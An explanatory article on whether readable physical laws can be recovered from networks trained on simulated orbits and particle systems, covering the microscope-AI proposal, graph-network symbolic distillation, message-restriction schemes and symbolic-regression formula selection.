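# Simulated physical systems with known laws as tests of what can be recovered from a trained network

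## Why test a network on a system whose law is already known?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs match a body of data. Researchers have trained such networks on simulated planets, on particles that push and pull on one another, and on taxi routes through Manhattan. In each case they already knew the rule behind the data and wanted to find out whether anyone could recover it from the trained network. Some groups recovered a correct force law. Others found networks that predicted accurately but showed no sign of the law, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether the law is missing from those networks or the tests fail to find it.

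These experiments are of interest partly because of microscope AI, Chris Olah's proposal for using AI without building agents, meaning systems that take actions in the world. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), when Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Developers could train a network only to predict some body of data, then inspect it to see what it had learned. People, rather than the network, would then act on what the inspection taught them. Olah's example is Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but inspecting the system would give them access to the knowledge of languages that it must contain in order to translate.

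Hubinger's later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), reduces the proposal to two steps. First, developers train a predictive model while using inspection tools to check that it does not perform optimisation, meaning a search for actions that would achieve some goal. Then they use the same tools to understand what the model learned about its data. Both steps have open problems. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some optimisation, which blurs the distinction the first step relies on. Olah himself thought microscopes would probably lose out to agents in competition. The experiments with known laws bear on the second step because they test whether people can extract what a model has learned.

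Researchers can already learn modest amounts by studying trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of research into the internal workings of networks, lists several cases, including chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters. But in *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) doubt that inspecting networks after training is a sound way to make scientific discoveries. They argue that interpretability explains the model and not the world, and that training for prediction does not constrain how a network organises its knowledge. Olah had written nearly the opposite, that understanding a model also requires understanding the data it works on. The disagreement is at least partly empirical, because it depends on whether networks that predict well do so by using the structure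 that produced the data. Researchers can check this on a system whose law is already known.

### Trial cases with a known answer

Suppose a researcher inspects a network trained on protein sequences and reports a rule that it seems to follow. The rule might be true of proteins, true of the network but false of proteins, or an artefact of the inspection method. These possibilities are hard to tell apart when nobody knows the right answer, and the wrong ones can look convincing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction inside the language model BERT. People assigned the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the inputs came from.

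One remedy is to test the method where the ground truth, the rule that the experimenter knows to be correct, is available for comparison. Some researchers write a simple program and compile it directly into a network's weights. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead trains language models to follow a randomly drawn decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, and then tests whether an investigator can predict the model's decisions on new inputs. *Pando* concedes that this sacrifices realism, but argues that a method which struggles in such a favourable setting is unlikely to manage a harder one. The same argument applies to simulated physics, but only when a method fails, since success on an easy case is little evidence of success on a hard one.

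In the orbit testbed, a program computes the paths of planets around a star, and the network receives their positions. In the particle testbed, experimenters choose the force law. They can use springs, electric charges or a law not found in nature, so they can check whether a method recovers unfamiliar formulas. The street testbed, which has no forces, uses a map of Manhattan as its ground truth and routes as its data, and the rule to recover is which corner each move leads to. All three systems have a known *state*, the set of quantities that determines the system's future. The state consists of positions, velocities and masses for planets, and of the current corner and destination for a taxi. A network's implicit representation of such states and how they change is its *world model*.

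An experimenter who trains a network on orbits knows what produced the orbits but, unlike a programmer who compiles an algorithm into a network, doesn't know what the network computes. If an extraction method then finds no law, the method may have missed it, or the network may never have learned it. Much of the later dispute is about which explanation is right. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative result of this sort with a transformer trained on orbits. Posner and colleagues take it as evidence that predictors often fail to learn the mechanism. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues instead that such apparent failures often result from damage done by the test.

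### The physics of an orbit

Johannes Kepler worked out three regularities of planetary motion in the early seventeenth century from Tycho Brahe's observations. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it comes closer to the Sun. The square of the period, the time for one circuit, is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis *a*, which is half the ellipse's longest diameter. The eccentricity *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is; it is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long thin ellipse. The planet's nearest distance from the Sun is a(1 − e) and its farthest is a(1 + e). The usual unit of distance is the astronomical unit (AU), roughly the Earth's distance from the Sun.

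Kepler's description already compressed the data greatly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an inventor of Kepler's day builds a mechanical neural network to predict Mars. One version fits a curve directly to the planet's apparent position in the sky over time. Another derives such curves from an underlying geometric model, as Kepler did. Both versions concern the same observations, but only the geometric one contains an orbit.

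Isaac Newton replaced the geometry with a cause. His second law states that force equals mass times acceleration. His law of gravitation gives the force between a star of mass M and a planet of mass m at distance r:

F = G m M / r²

Here G is a constant of nature, and the force pulls the two bodies towards each other. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, which is why the law is called "inverse-square". Dividing the force by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r², directed at the star. To predict an orbit, one computes the acceleration at the planet's present position, uses it to update the velocity over a short interval, moves the planet at that velocity, and repeats. The resulting orbit is an ellipse, even though the law contains no description of one.

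Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, apply this contrast to trained networks. They call a model *Keplerian* if it fits an overall shape to the past positions and continues the curve, and *Newtonian* if it computes the force from the current state and uses it to step the motion forward.

Two quantities stay constant along any undisturbed orbit and make the calculations much shorter. Per unit of planetary mass, and with the star heavy enough to count as motionless, they are:

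energy: E = v²/2 − GM/r

angular momentum: L = r × (the part of the velocity at right angles to the line from the star)

Saying that L is constant is equivalent to Kepler's equal-areas rule, because the line sweeps out area at the rate L/2. Researchers also use both quantities to check a network's predicted paths, but a wrong prediction can pass the check. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, point out that a predicted motion can hold its energy constant at the wrong amplitude, or trace the right curve at the wrong speed.

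### How a network learns from a sequence

The networks at the centre of the dispute are mostly transformers, general-purpose sequence networks that also underlie chatbots. A transformer predicts the next item of a sequence from the preceding ones, and its *context length* is the number of past items it can use. The items, called tokens, come from a finite list. Text is easy to split into tokens, but an orbit consists of continuous coordinates, so researchers must first divide these into bins, a step called tokenisation. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. With the bins numbered from zero, a planet at x = 1 AU gets token 3,570.

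The network represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and does all further computation on these lists. Embeddings start out random, so the embedding of bin 3,570 is initially no more related to that of its neighbour, 3,571, than to that of a bin on the far side of the star. The network has to learn from the data that the two neighbouring bins are close together.

A network trained by *next-token prediction* assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure takes the probability p assigned to the token that actually came next, computes the penalty −log p, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The penalty falls over millions of sequences. This first, broad round of training is called *pre-training*. *Fine-tuning* means training the same network further on a new task, for example on a small set of positions labelled with the gravitational force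 at each. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a test that relies on it examines a somewhat different network from the one pre-training produced.

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. *Mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. *R squared* (R²) is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect predictor scores 1 and one that always outputs the average scores 0. The same error gives a higher R² when the data are more spread out, so an R² close to 1 should be read together with the range of the data. For a planet on a circle of radius 1 AU, the x coordinate has a variance of 0.5, and a typical error of 0.01 AU gives an R² of 1 − 0.0001/0.5 = 0.9998. On a circle of radius 10 AU, the same error gives 0.999998.

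Test cases that resemble the training data in range and kind are *in-distribution*, and cases outside it are *out-of-distribution*. The distinction depends on what varied in training. If a network was trained on stars of many masses, but each star's mass stayed constant, a heavy star would be in-distribution and a star whose mass changes halfway through a sequence would be out-of-distribution.

### A star that doubles in mass

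A Keplerian model and a Newtonian model both predict that a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 AU with a period of 1 year will stay on the circle and return to its starting point after a year. No test on this orbit, however precise, can distinguish the two models by their outputs.

A simulator can double the star's mass instantly with one line of code, though no real star does this. The planet's position and velocity are the same just after the change as just before, so continuing the old curve gives the old orbit, with a radius of 1 AU and a period of 1 year.

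For Newton's answer, write k for the original value of GM. On a circle the acceleration v²/r must equal GM/r², so at r = 1 the original speed satisfies v² = k. (In these units v is 2π AU per year, which makes k equal to 4π².) After the doubling, GM is 2k, and the two conserved quantities have the values

E = k/2 − 2k = −3k/2

L² = k

At the nearest and farthest points of the new orbit the planet moves at right angles to the line from the star, so there v = L/r. Putting this into the energy formula gives

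−3k/2 = k/(2r²) − 2k/r

Multiplying by 2r²/k and rearranging gives 3r² − 4r + 1 = 0, or (3r − 1)(r − 1) = 0. The extreme distances are therefore 1 AU and 1/3 AU. The semi-major axis is half their sum, 2/3 AU. The eccentricity is their difference divided by their sum, (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5.

Kepler's third law gives the period once Newton's theory supplies the constant of proportionality, which contains the star's mass: T² = 4π²a³/(GM). With GM = 2k = 8π² and a³ = 8/27, T² = (8/27)/2 = 4/27, so T is about 0.385 years.

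| | Old curve continued | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-major axis | 1 AU | 2/3 AU |
| Eccentricity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nearest distance to the star | 1 AU | 1/3 AU |
| Period | 1 year | 0.385 years |

The predictions soon differ. About 70 days after the change, the planet is at its closest point to the star, on the opposite side from where it started, and is moving at three times its original speed. The continued curve puts it 69 degrees along the old circle, about 1.16 AU from its true position.

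For the comparison to be fair, the predictor must be able to detect that the star's mass has changed, because a sequence of positions does not list masses. A Newtonian model can find the new GM from three closely spaced positions after the doubling. These give two successive velocities, the change between them gives the acceleration, and multiplying by r² gives GM. A Keplerian model can also recover eventually if it discards the old positions and fits a new ellipse to the new ones. The two models' predictions therefore differ most just after the change, and a test that waits for most of a new orbit before scoring may miss the difference.

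The choice of score also matters. Christou and colleagues include doubled stellar mass among their tests of force predictions, but they score only the force's direction, which doesn't depend on the star's mass. They say further work must test how the force's magnitude scales with mass.

### Predictions, encoded laws and readable laws

Researchers can test whether a trained network's predictions are right, whether the network encodes the law internally, or whether people can extract the law in a form they can read. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the next.

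Correct predictions are the easiest result to check, but the doubled star shows that they are weak evidence of what a network has learned when every test case resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning generally, noting that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts.

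Researchers commonly use a *linear probe* to find out whether a network encodes a law. They freeze the network's weights, record its internal activations, and fit a linear map from the activations to some quantity such as the force. A good fit shows that the quantity can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it, because probes detect correlations, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* stresses. For example, on a circular orbit with a radius of 1 AU, the acceleration vector is the position vector multiplied by −4π². Any network that represents position linearly will therefore get a perfect score on a linear probe for force, whether or not anything in it corresponds to an inverse-square law. On elongated orbits the multiplier changes with distance, so representing position linearly is no longer enough. A probe for force is therefore informative only if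 the test orbits cover a good range of distances. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

A readable law is a formula or map that a person can write down and apply elsewhere. One way to obtain a formula is *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short expression that fits given inputs and outputs. Microscope AI needs a readable law, which a probe cannot supply alone. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a network may encode force without producing Newton's equation, and whoever fits the probe must already know to look for force. This is easy with orbits because the simulator can output the true force at every step. In a field whose laws nobody has found, there would be no such values to fit the probe to.

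A readable law also makes claims about the network easier to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a claim stated as a formula is almost automatically falsifiable and predictive. If someone reports that a network computes GmM/r², then doubling M in its input, or showing it motion around a star twice as heavy, should double the force it computes at any given distance.

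## How can a force law be read out of a graph network?

Miles Cranmer and colleagues recovered readable force laws by using a network whose structure already resembles a calculation with forces. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, set out the idea in a short workshop paper. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, then tried it on more laws and compared several ways of training the network. (An *inductive bias* is the kind of function a learner tends towards when the data leave several possible.)

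Both papers use a *graph network*, which treats objects as nodes, computes a vector called a *message* for each pair of objects, and adds up the messages each object receives. Once the network predicts well, the researchers fit a short formula to its messages. This is *symbolic distillation*, which is symbolic regression applied to the inputs and outputs of a trained network or part of one.

### From pairs of particles to accelerations

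Each node holds one particle's position, velocity, mass and charge. Write sᵢ for these features of particle i. The network predicts the particle's acceleration aᵢ as follows:

message from j to i: eᵢⱼ = φ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

summed message: ēᵢ = the sum of eᵢⱼ over all other particles j

acceleration: aᵢ = ψ(sᵢ, ēᵢ)

The edge function φ and the node function ψ are small neural networks. In the 2020 paper, each has two hidden layers of 300 units. The same φ handles every pair, so the network cannot learn a separate rule for each pair. In Newton's mechanics, φ would give the force that j exerts on i, the sum over all j would be the net force on i, and ψ would divide that force by the mass of i.

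Training does not require the network to divide the computation this way. The weights start random, and training penalises only the difference between predicted and simulated accelerations (or changes in velocity over one time step, in the 2019 network), so the network never receives forces as targets. Its input is each particle's full state, including the mass, which is easier to work from than the past positions given to the transformers in the orbit experiments.

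The 2020 simulations used six force laws, in two and three dimensions, with 4 or 8 bodies:

| Law | Force between particles 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 1/r | attraction of size m₁m₂/r |
| Inverse-square | attraction of size m₁m₂/r² |
| Charge | size q₁q₂/r², repelling like charges and attracting opposite ones |
| Spring | proportional to r − 1, pulling the pair towards a separation of 1 |
| Damped spring | the spring force plus a drag that opposes the motion |
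| Discontinuous | zero when r is below 2, attraction beyond |

Each dataset contained 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps each, with random masses, positions and velocities, and charges of +1 or −1. The 2019 paper had used six bodies under a 1/r law in two dimensions and an inverse-square law in two and three dimensions. It also included a hanging string of ten nodes with fixed ends.

To extract a law, Cranmer and colleagues ran the trained network on samples of the data and recorded the message component that varied most. They passed 5,000 examples to a symbolic regression program, which searched for a formula that balanced error against length. The program's inputs were the masses, the charges, the displacements Δx, Δy and Δz, and the distance r. The researchers computed the displacements and distance from the raw coordinates to make the search easier, so they supplied a little of the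 physics at this stage too.

For the 1/r law in two dimensions, the 2019 network gave

(0.46 m₂Δy − 1.55 m₂Δx)/r²

Since Δx/r is the x part of a vector of length 1 pointing from one particle to the other, Δx/r² is the x part of a pull of size 1/r. The formula therefore describes a 1/r pull proportional to the sender's mass. The coefficients 0.46 and −1.55 mean that this message component measures the pull along an axis tilted from x and y.

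A spring network from 2020 gave

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The true spring force has components proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), so the recovered formula is very nearly a linear combination of them. For the discontinuous law, the search returned an "if" expression that switches on at exactly r = 2. Its accuracy beyond that point is harder to judge, because the force grows as r² in the paper's main text, but the potential in the appendix implies that it grows as r − 1. The recovered formula matches the main text.

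### Why the messages should be forces

The two papers give an argument, which they describe as a sketch and not a rigorous proof, that a good predictor of this kind has little choice but to put forces in its messages. Hold the receiving particle fixed and write g(e) for the node function's output when the summed message is e. Ignore the receiver's mass, so that this output is the net force, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. With one sender,

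g(e₁) = f₁

where f₁ is the true force from that sender. With two senders,

g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(e₁) + g(e₂)

A continuous function that obeys this rule for all the messages it can receive is linear, so g multiplies the summed message by a matrix. If g is also invertible, each message equals the inverse matrix times the true force. This matrix can rotate, stretch or mix the force's components, but an inverse-square force still produces messages that follow an inverse-square law.

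The argument assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, that its messages have as many components as the force, and that its node function is invertible. The third assumption more or less follows from the first two, because forces can point in any direction, and a linear map that produces all of them from messages of the same dimension is invertible.

However, the matrix may depend on the receiver, because the argument holds the receiver fixed. For example, one network could encode forces in its messages and later divide by the receiver's mass, while another could encode accelerations directly and need no division.

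The researchers trained each network on a fixed number of bodies, never with a single sender, so the step from one sender to two no longer holds. Each message can then contain a constant offset. With seven senders, the messages might be f + b, and the node function could subtract 7b without any loss of accuracy. The small constants left over in some of the recovered formulas may be offsets of this kind. If the messages have only as many components as the force, the offset is nearly all the extra freedom the network has. Swapping one sender for another must change the output by the difference between their forces, regardless of the other senders, and that still makes g linear apart from a constant. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledge that even a narrow message could in principle contain an elaborate code.

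With wider messages, a graph network can predict perfectly even though its messages contain no force law. For example, suppose a receiver has two senders of equal mass on the same side of it, at distances 1 and 2, under an inverse-square law. If the edge function outputs (r, r²), which is not a force, the messages are (1, 1) and (2, 4), and their sum is (3, 5). Only the distances 1 and 2 add up to 3 and have squares that add up to 5, so the node function can recover both distances from the sum and compute the net force, 1 + 1/4, itself.

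This scheme fails with three senders. Senders at distances 1, 2 and 3 give the sum (6, 14), but so do senders at about 0.85, 2.5 and 2.65. The net force is about 1.36 in the first case and 1.69 in the second, and no node function can output both from the same sum.

In their 2019 paper, Cranmer and colleagues call such schemes cheating and test for them indirectly. They trained networks with messages of various widths on the three-dimensional inverse-square law, using either 4 or 6 bodies, and tested them with other numbers of bodies. As bodies were added, errors rose steeply for networks with messages wider than 3 components, while networks with 2 or 3 components did better. The researchers presume that the wide networks had divided the force calculation between the edge and node functions, but they did not decode the wide messages to check.

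### Four ways of training the network

The 2020 paper compares four training schemes that differ only in how they restrict the messages:

- The *standard* scheme gives each message 100 components and no restriction.
- The *bottleneck* scheme gives each message exactly as many components as the space has dimensions, 2 or 3.
- The *L1* scheme keeps 100 components but adds a penalty proportional to their absolute size, which drives components the network does not need towards zero.
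- The *KL* scheme, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, makes each of 100 components a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network chooses. A component with mean 0 and variance 1 is pure noise and costs nothing, and the penalty grows as a component departs from this.

Cranmer and colleagues took the 2 or 3 components that varied most (for KL, those that differed most from pure noise) and tried to express each as a linear combination of the true force's components. The table gives the R² of that fit and whether symbolic regression then recovered the law. The paper's tables of fits and recoveries omit the damped and discontinuous laws, which leaves eight cases.

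| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| Inverse-square, 2D | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| Inverse-square, 3D | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
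| Spring, 2D | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |
| Laws recovered | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The next table gives the prediction error on new simulations. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable, because accelerations differ greatly in size between laws.

| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
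|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Charge, 3D | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| Inverse-square, 2D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Inverse-square, 3D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |

The standard network predicts about as well as the bottleneck network in every row, and on two-dimensional charges it is the best of the four, but it yielded no law. Prediction errors alone could not show which network had readable messages. This is discouraging for microscope AI, because the researchers had to arrange for readability before training and could not expect the same method to work on just any accurate network.

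The standard network may still contain information about pairwise forces, even though its R² in the table is low. That R² measures how well the force predicts a message component, whereas a linear probe predicts the force from the activations. A message could contain the force along with much other information, spread over 100 components, and still have an R² close to zero. The paper reports no probe of all 100 components, so the table shows only that this method could not recover the law.

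Unlike the standard network, a KL network can predict poorly and still yield the force law. On the two-dimensional spring, symbolic regression recovered the law from the KL network even though its error was almost forty times the L1 network's. Part of that error probably comes from the noise that the KL scheme adds to the messages. R² does not reliably predict recovery either. With KL, the search succeeded on the three-dimensional spring at an R² of 0.214 but failed on the two-dimensional inverse-square law at 0.770.

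The search program also matters. The paper's text lists the same three-dimensional KL spring as a failure, with the useless formula 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, but its table lists it as a success. The result in the text came from a program called eureqa and the one in the table from a newer program, PySR, although Cranmer and colleagues found that the two gave equivalent results for formulas this simple when run for long enough.

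The L1 scheme fails to recover the force only for charges, where the R² is close to zero, although its predictions are as accurate as those of the other schemes. The paper does not explain this. One possibility is that the messages held the sender's electric field, of size q₂/r², and the node function multiplied it by the receiver's charge q₁. The linear argument permits this, since the matrix may depend on the receiver. Because q₁ is +1 or −1 at random, the message would then match the force's direction for half the receivers and oppose it for the rest, which would bring the R² close to zero. But symbolic regression should then have found the formula for the field, and the paper doesn't report one.

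The bottleneck scheme recovered every law, but the researchers had to know the right number of message components in advance. That is easy for forces in ordinary space, but it would be hard in a field where nobody knows what the objects are exchanging. The 2019 paper suggests finding the number by narrowing the messages until performance gets worse. L1 can reveal it without this search. In the 2020 paper's application to dark matter, L1 left one component with a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the other 99 below 0.00000001.

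### SymTorch and the pruned network

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software library that automates symbolic distillation. The library records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network, runs PySR on them, and can replace that part with the resulting formula. The paper demonstrates the library by repeating the particle experiment with four bodies in two dimensions and adding a fifth scheme, *pruning*. A pruned network starts with wide messages. At intervals during training, the library measures how much each message component varies over 10,240 sample points and switches off those that vary least. Pruning ends 65% of the way through training, which then continues with the remaining components.

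Tan and colleagues fitted a formula to two message components per network. The table gives the prediction error, followed by the number of components for which they recovered the right form.

| Law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 18.20, 0 of 2 | 19.12, 2 of 2 | 18.06, 1 of 2 | 39.80, 0 of 2 | 19.40, 2 of 2 |
| 1/r | 0.26, 1 of 2 | 0.25, 2 of 2 | 0.32, 2 of 2 | 15.40, 0 of 2 | 0.28, 2 of 2 |
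| Inverse-square | 24.07, 1 of 2 | 25.25, 2 of 2 | 21.67, 1 of 2 | 57.80, 2 of 2 | 23.77, 2 of 2 |
| Spring | 0.24, 2 of 2 | 0.16, 2 of 2 | 0.20, 2 of 2 | 7.29, 2 of 2 | 0.23, 2 of 2 |

Pruning matches the bottleneck's 8 out of 8 at a similar prediction error. The starkest result of 2020 is weaker in the replication, where the standard network gives 4 out of 8 components of the right form. Some of these recoveries are only partial. In the standard spring network, both formulas contain Δy and neither contains Δx, so together they don't describe the sideways part of the force. The KL scheme recovered the 1/r law and missed the inverse-square law in 2020, but did the reverse in 2026. A single success or failure therefore seems to be weak evidence about a scheme that restricts the messages only loosely.

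It is doubtful that pruning avoids the need to know the system's dimension beforehand, which Tan and colleagues claim as its advantage over the bottleneck. They describe the procedure as shrinking the messages until they match the dimension of the system. In the *Pruning Demo* in SymTorch's documentation, the user sets the final number of components at the start, and training determines only which ones are kept.

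The 1/r and inverse-square formulas recovered in the replication contain the sender's mass m₂ but not the receiver's mass m₁, although Newton's force is proportional to both. The formulas quoted for these laws in 2019 and 2020 also lack m₁. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can just as well compute the acceleration each sender causes, in which m₁ cancels, and the node function then passes on the total. The predictions are the same either way, so one has to check whether the node function divides by m₁ to learn which quantity the messages hold. A researcher who did not already know Newton's law might mistake the acceleration formula for the force and conclude that the force does not depend on the receiver's mass.

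### Are the messages really forces?

Han, Kammer and Fink (2022), in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, object that the 2020 paper's evidence, a linear correlation between messages and forces, is a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for having learned the interaction. They retrained Cranmer's network on 8-particle systems, with messages of the same dimension as the force. They then checked whether the inferred pairwise forces matched the true ones and whether the forces between two particles were equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The network predicted accelerations well but failed both checks.

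Part of the failure may come from the scoring, because the linear argument shows only that the messages are a matrix times the force, while a direct comparison counts any rotation or change of scale as an error. The action–reaction failures are harder to explain this way, because multiplying all forces by the same matrix leaves opposite forces opposite. Messages that break the rule must therefore differ from the forces in some other way. They could include a constant offset or be divided by the receiver's mass, and the missing m₁ suggests that some of these networks do the latter.

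Han and colleagues propose replacing the trainable node function with Newton's second law, so that the network adds up the messages and divides by the receiver's mass. Even when the number of bodies is fixed, this removes the freedom that the original design leaves for messages to differ from forces. If each message contained an extra term besides the force, the extra terms would have to cancel in every sum. But moving one sender changes only that sender's term, so the term cannot depend on the sender's position or any other property of the sender. All the terms for a given receiver are therefore equal, and they add up to zero only if each is zero.

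Their experiments support this reasoning. Accelerations were only slightly more accurate than with the original network, but errors in the pairwise forces fell by two to three orders of magnitude. In a simulation of 258 argon atoms, the pairwise force errors again fell more than a hundredfold. Keeping the trainable node function and adding a penalty for breaking the action–reaction rule helped much less. With the fixed node function, however, the researcher has to know the second law already and can discover only the force that goes into it.

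The objection matters less than these numbers suggest for a reader who wants the formula, since symbolic regression can recover the right dependence on distance from a rotated or rescaled force. It matters more for the claim that the network itself has learned Newtonian forces. The standard networks show that whether messages can be interpreted as forces depends on how the researcher restricts them and on which changes to them the node function can undo. This contradicts *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review of the field, which credits the method's success to the "inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces".

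### Beyond particles

*Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) extends the same approach from particle motion to partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary over space and time. The program needs to find only the interaction between two neighbouring points, however many neighbours each point has.

The formulas become much harder to read in chemistry. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) distil formulas from networks that predict properties of crystals, molecules and catalytic surfaces. Cranmer and colleagues fixed by hand how messages flow through the network, but Yao and colleagues let a search program choose this, including whether a node takes the sum, average, maximum or minimum of its messages.

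For molecules binding to metal surfaces, the most accurate model that Yao and colleagues distilled has 1,912 coefficients and terms. Penalizing extra terms reduces this to 801 but raises the typical error from 0.23 to 0.27 electronvolts. They then prune further to get formulas short enough to interpret. The particle experiments hardly face this choice between accuracy and length, because the experimenters had put a short pairwise law into the data. In the chemical cases, nobody knows whether a short law exists, and there is no ground truth to show whether the pruned terms were network errors or part of the chemistry.

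## Why not fit a formula to the simulation data directly?

The graph-network method ends with a symbolic regression on the network's messages. A simulator supplies every particle's position and acceleration, so a researcher could skip the network and run symbolic regression on those numbers directly. This works well when the law involves few variables. With many interacting bodies, the search for a formula becomes far too large, and the network helps mainly by breaking the problem into small pieces. Using the network leaves some doubt about whether the resulting formula describes the network or only the physics.

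### How symbolic regression works

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as an *expression tree*, whose leaves are variables and constants and whose branching points are operators such as + and ×. Cranmer and colleagues measured complexity in their 2020 paper by counting operators, constants and variables, with exponentials, logarithms and "if" expressions counting three times. For example, −0.282m₂Δy has complexity 5, because its tree has three leaves (the constant, m₂ and Δy) and two multiplications.

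The program keeps a population of formulas and changes them at random. A mutation may swap one operator for another, add an operator with new arguments, or replace a whole branch with a constant. PySR also exchanges branches between formulas, simplifies them and tunes their constants. Short, accurate formulas survive and are changed again, much as in natural selection. The computation needed for such a search grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators.

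The output is a list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity. Longer formulas usually fit better, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding when extra length is worthwhile. Cranmer and colleagues compared each formula with the next simpler one on the list:

score = (ln of the simpler formula's error − ln of this formula's error) / increase in complexity

They chose the formula with the highest score. Because the score uses the logarithm of the error, halving the error counts the same whether the error is large or small.

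### The rule applied to an inverse-square law

The appendix of the 2020 paper lists candidate formulas for one message component of a bottleneck network trained on the two-dimensional inverse-square law. The correct formula has the form m₂(aΔx + bΔy)/r³, possibly plus a constant, because Δx/r³ and Δy/r³ give the x and y components of an inverse-square force. The scores in the last column are calculated from the published errors.

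| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0148 | 1570.1 | – |
| 3 | −0.474Δy | 1559.0 | 0.004 |
| 5 | −0.282m₂Δy | 1551.3 | 0.002 |
| 6 | −7.32Δy/r | 1520.9 | 0.020 |
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.099 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
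| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

The formula −142m₂Δy/r³ has the highest score. The error falls from 913.8 to 160.3 as complexity rises from 8 to 12, so the score is ln(913.8/160.3)/4 = 0.435. This formula has the right dependence on distance and on the sender's mass, but it leaves out Δx. The formula at complexity 20 includes both directions and has an error almost nine times smaller, but it scores slightly lower. The two differ mainly in that the longer formula gives the pull along an axis tilted about 7 degrees from the y axis, rather than exactly along y.

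The fuller formula would have been selected if the program had written it more compactly. The program's version contains m₂ twice. Factoring it out gives (6.07 + m₂(19.9Δx − 154Δy))/r³, the same function with one fewer m₂ and one fewer multiplication. This version has complexity 18 and a score of 0.664, but the formula the program listed at that complexity has more than twice the error. A random search does not always find the best formula at each complexity, so a close decision can depend on how the program writes an expression.

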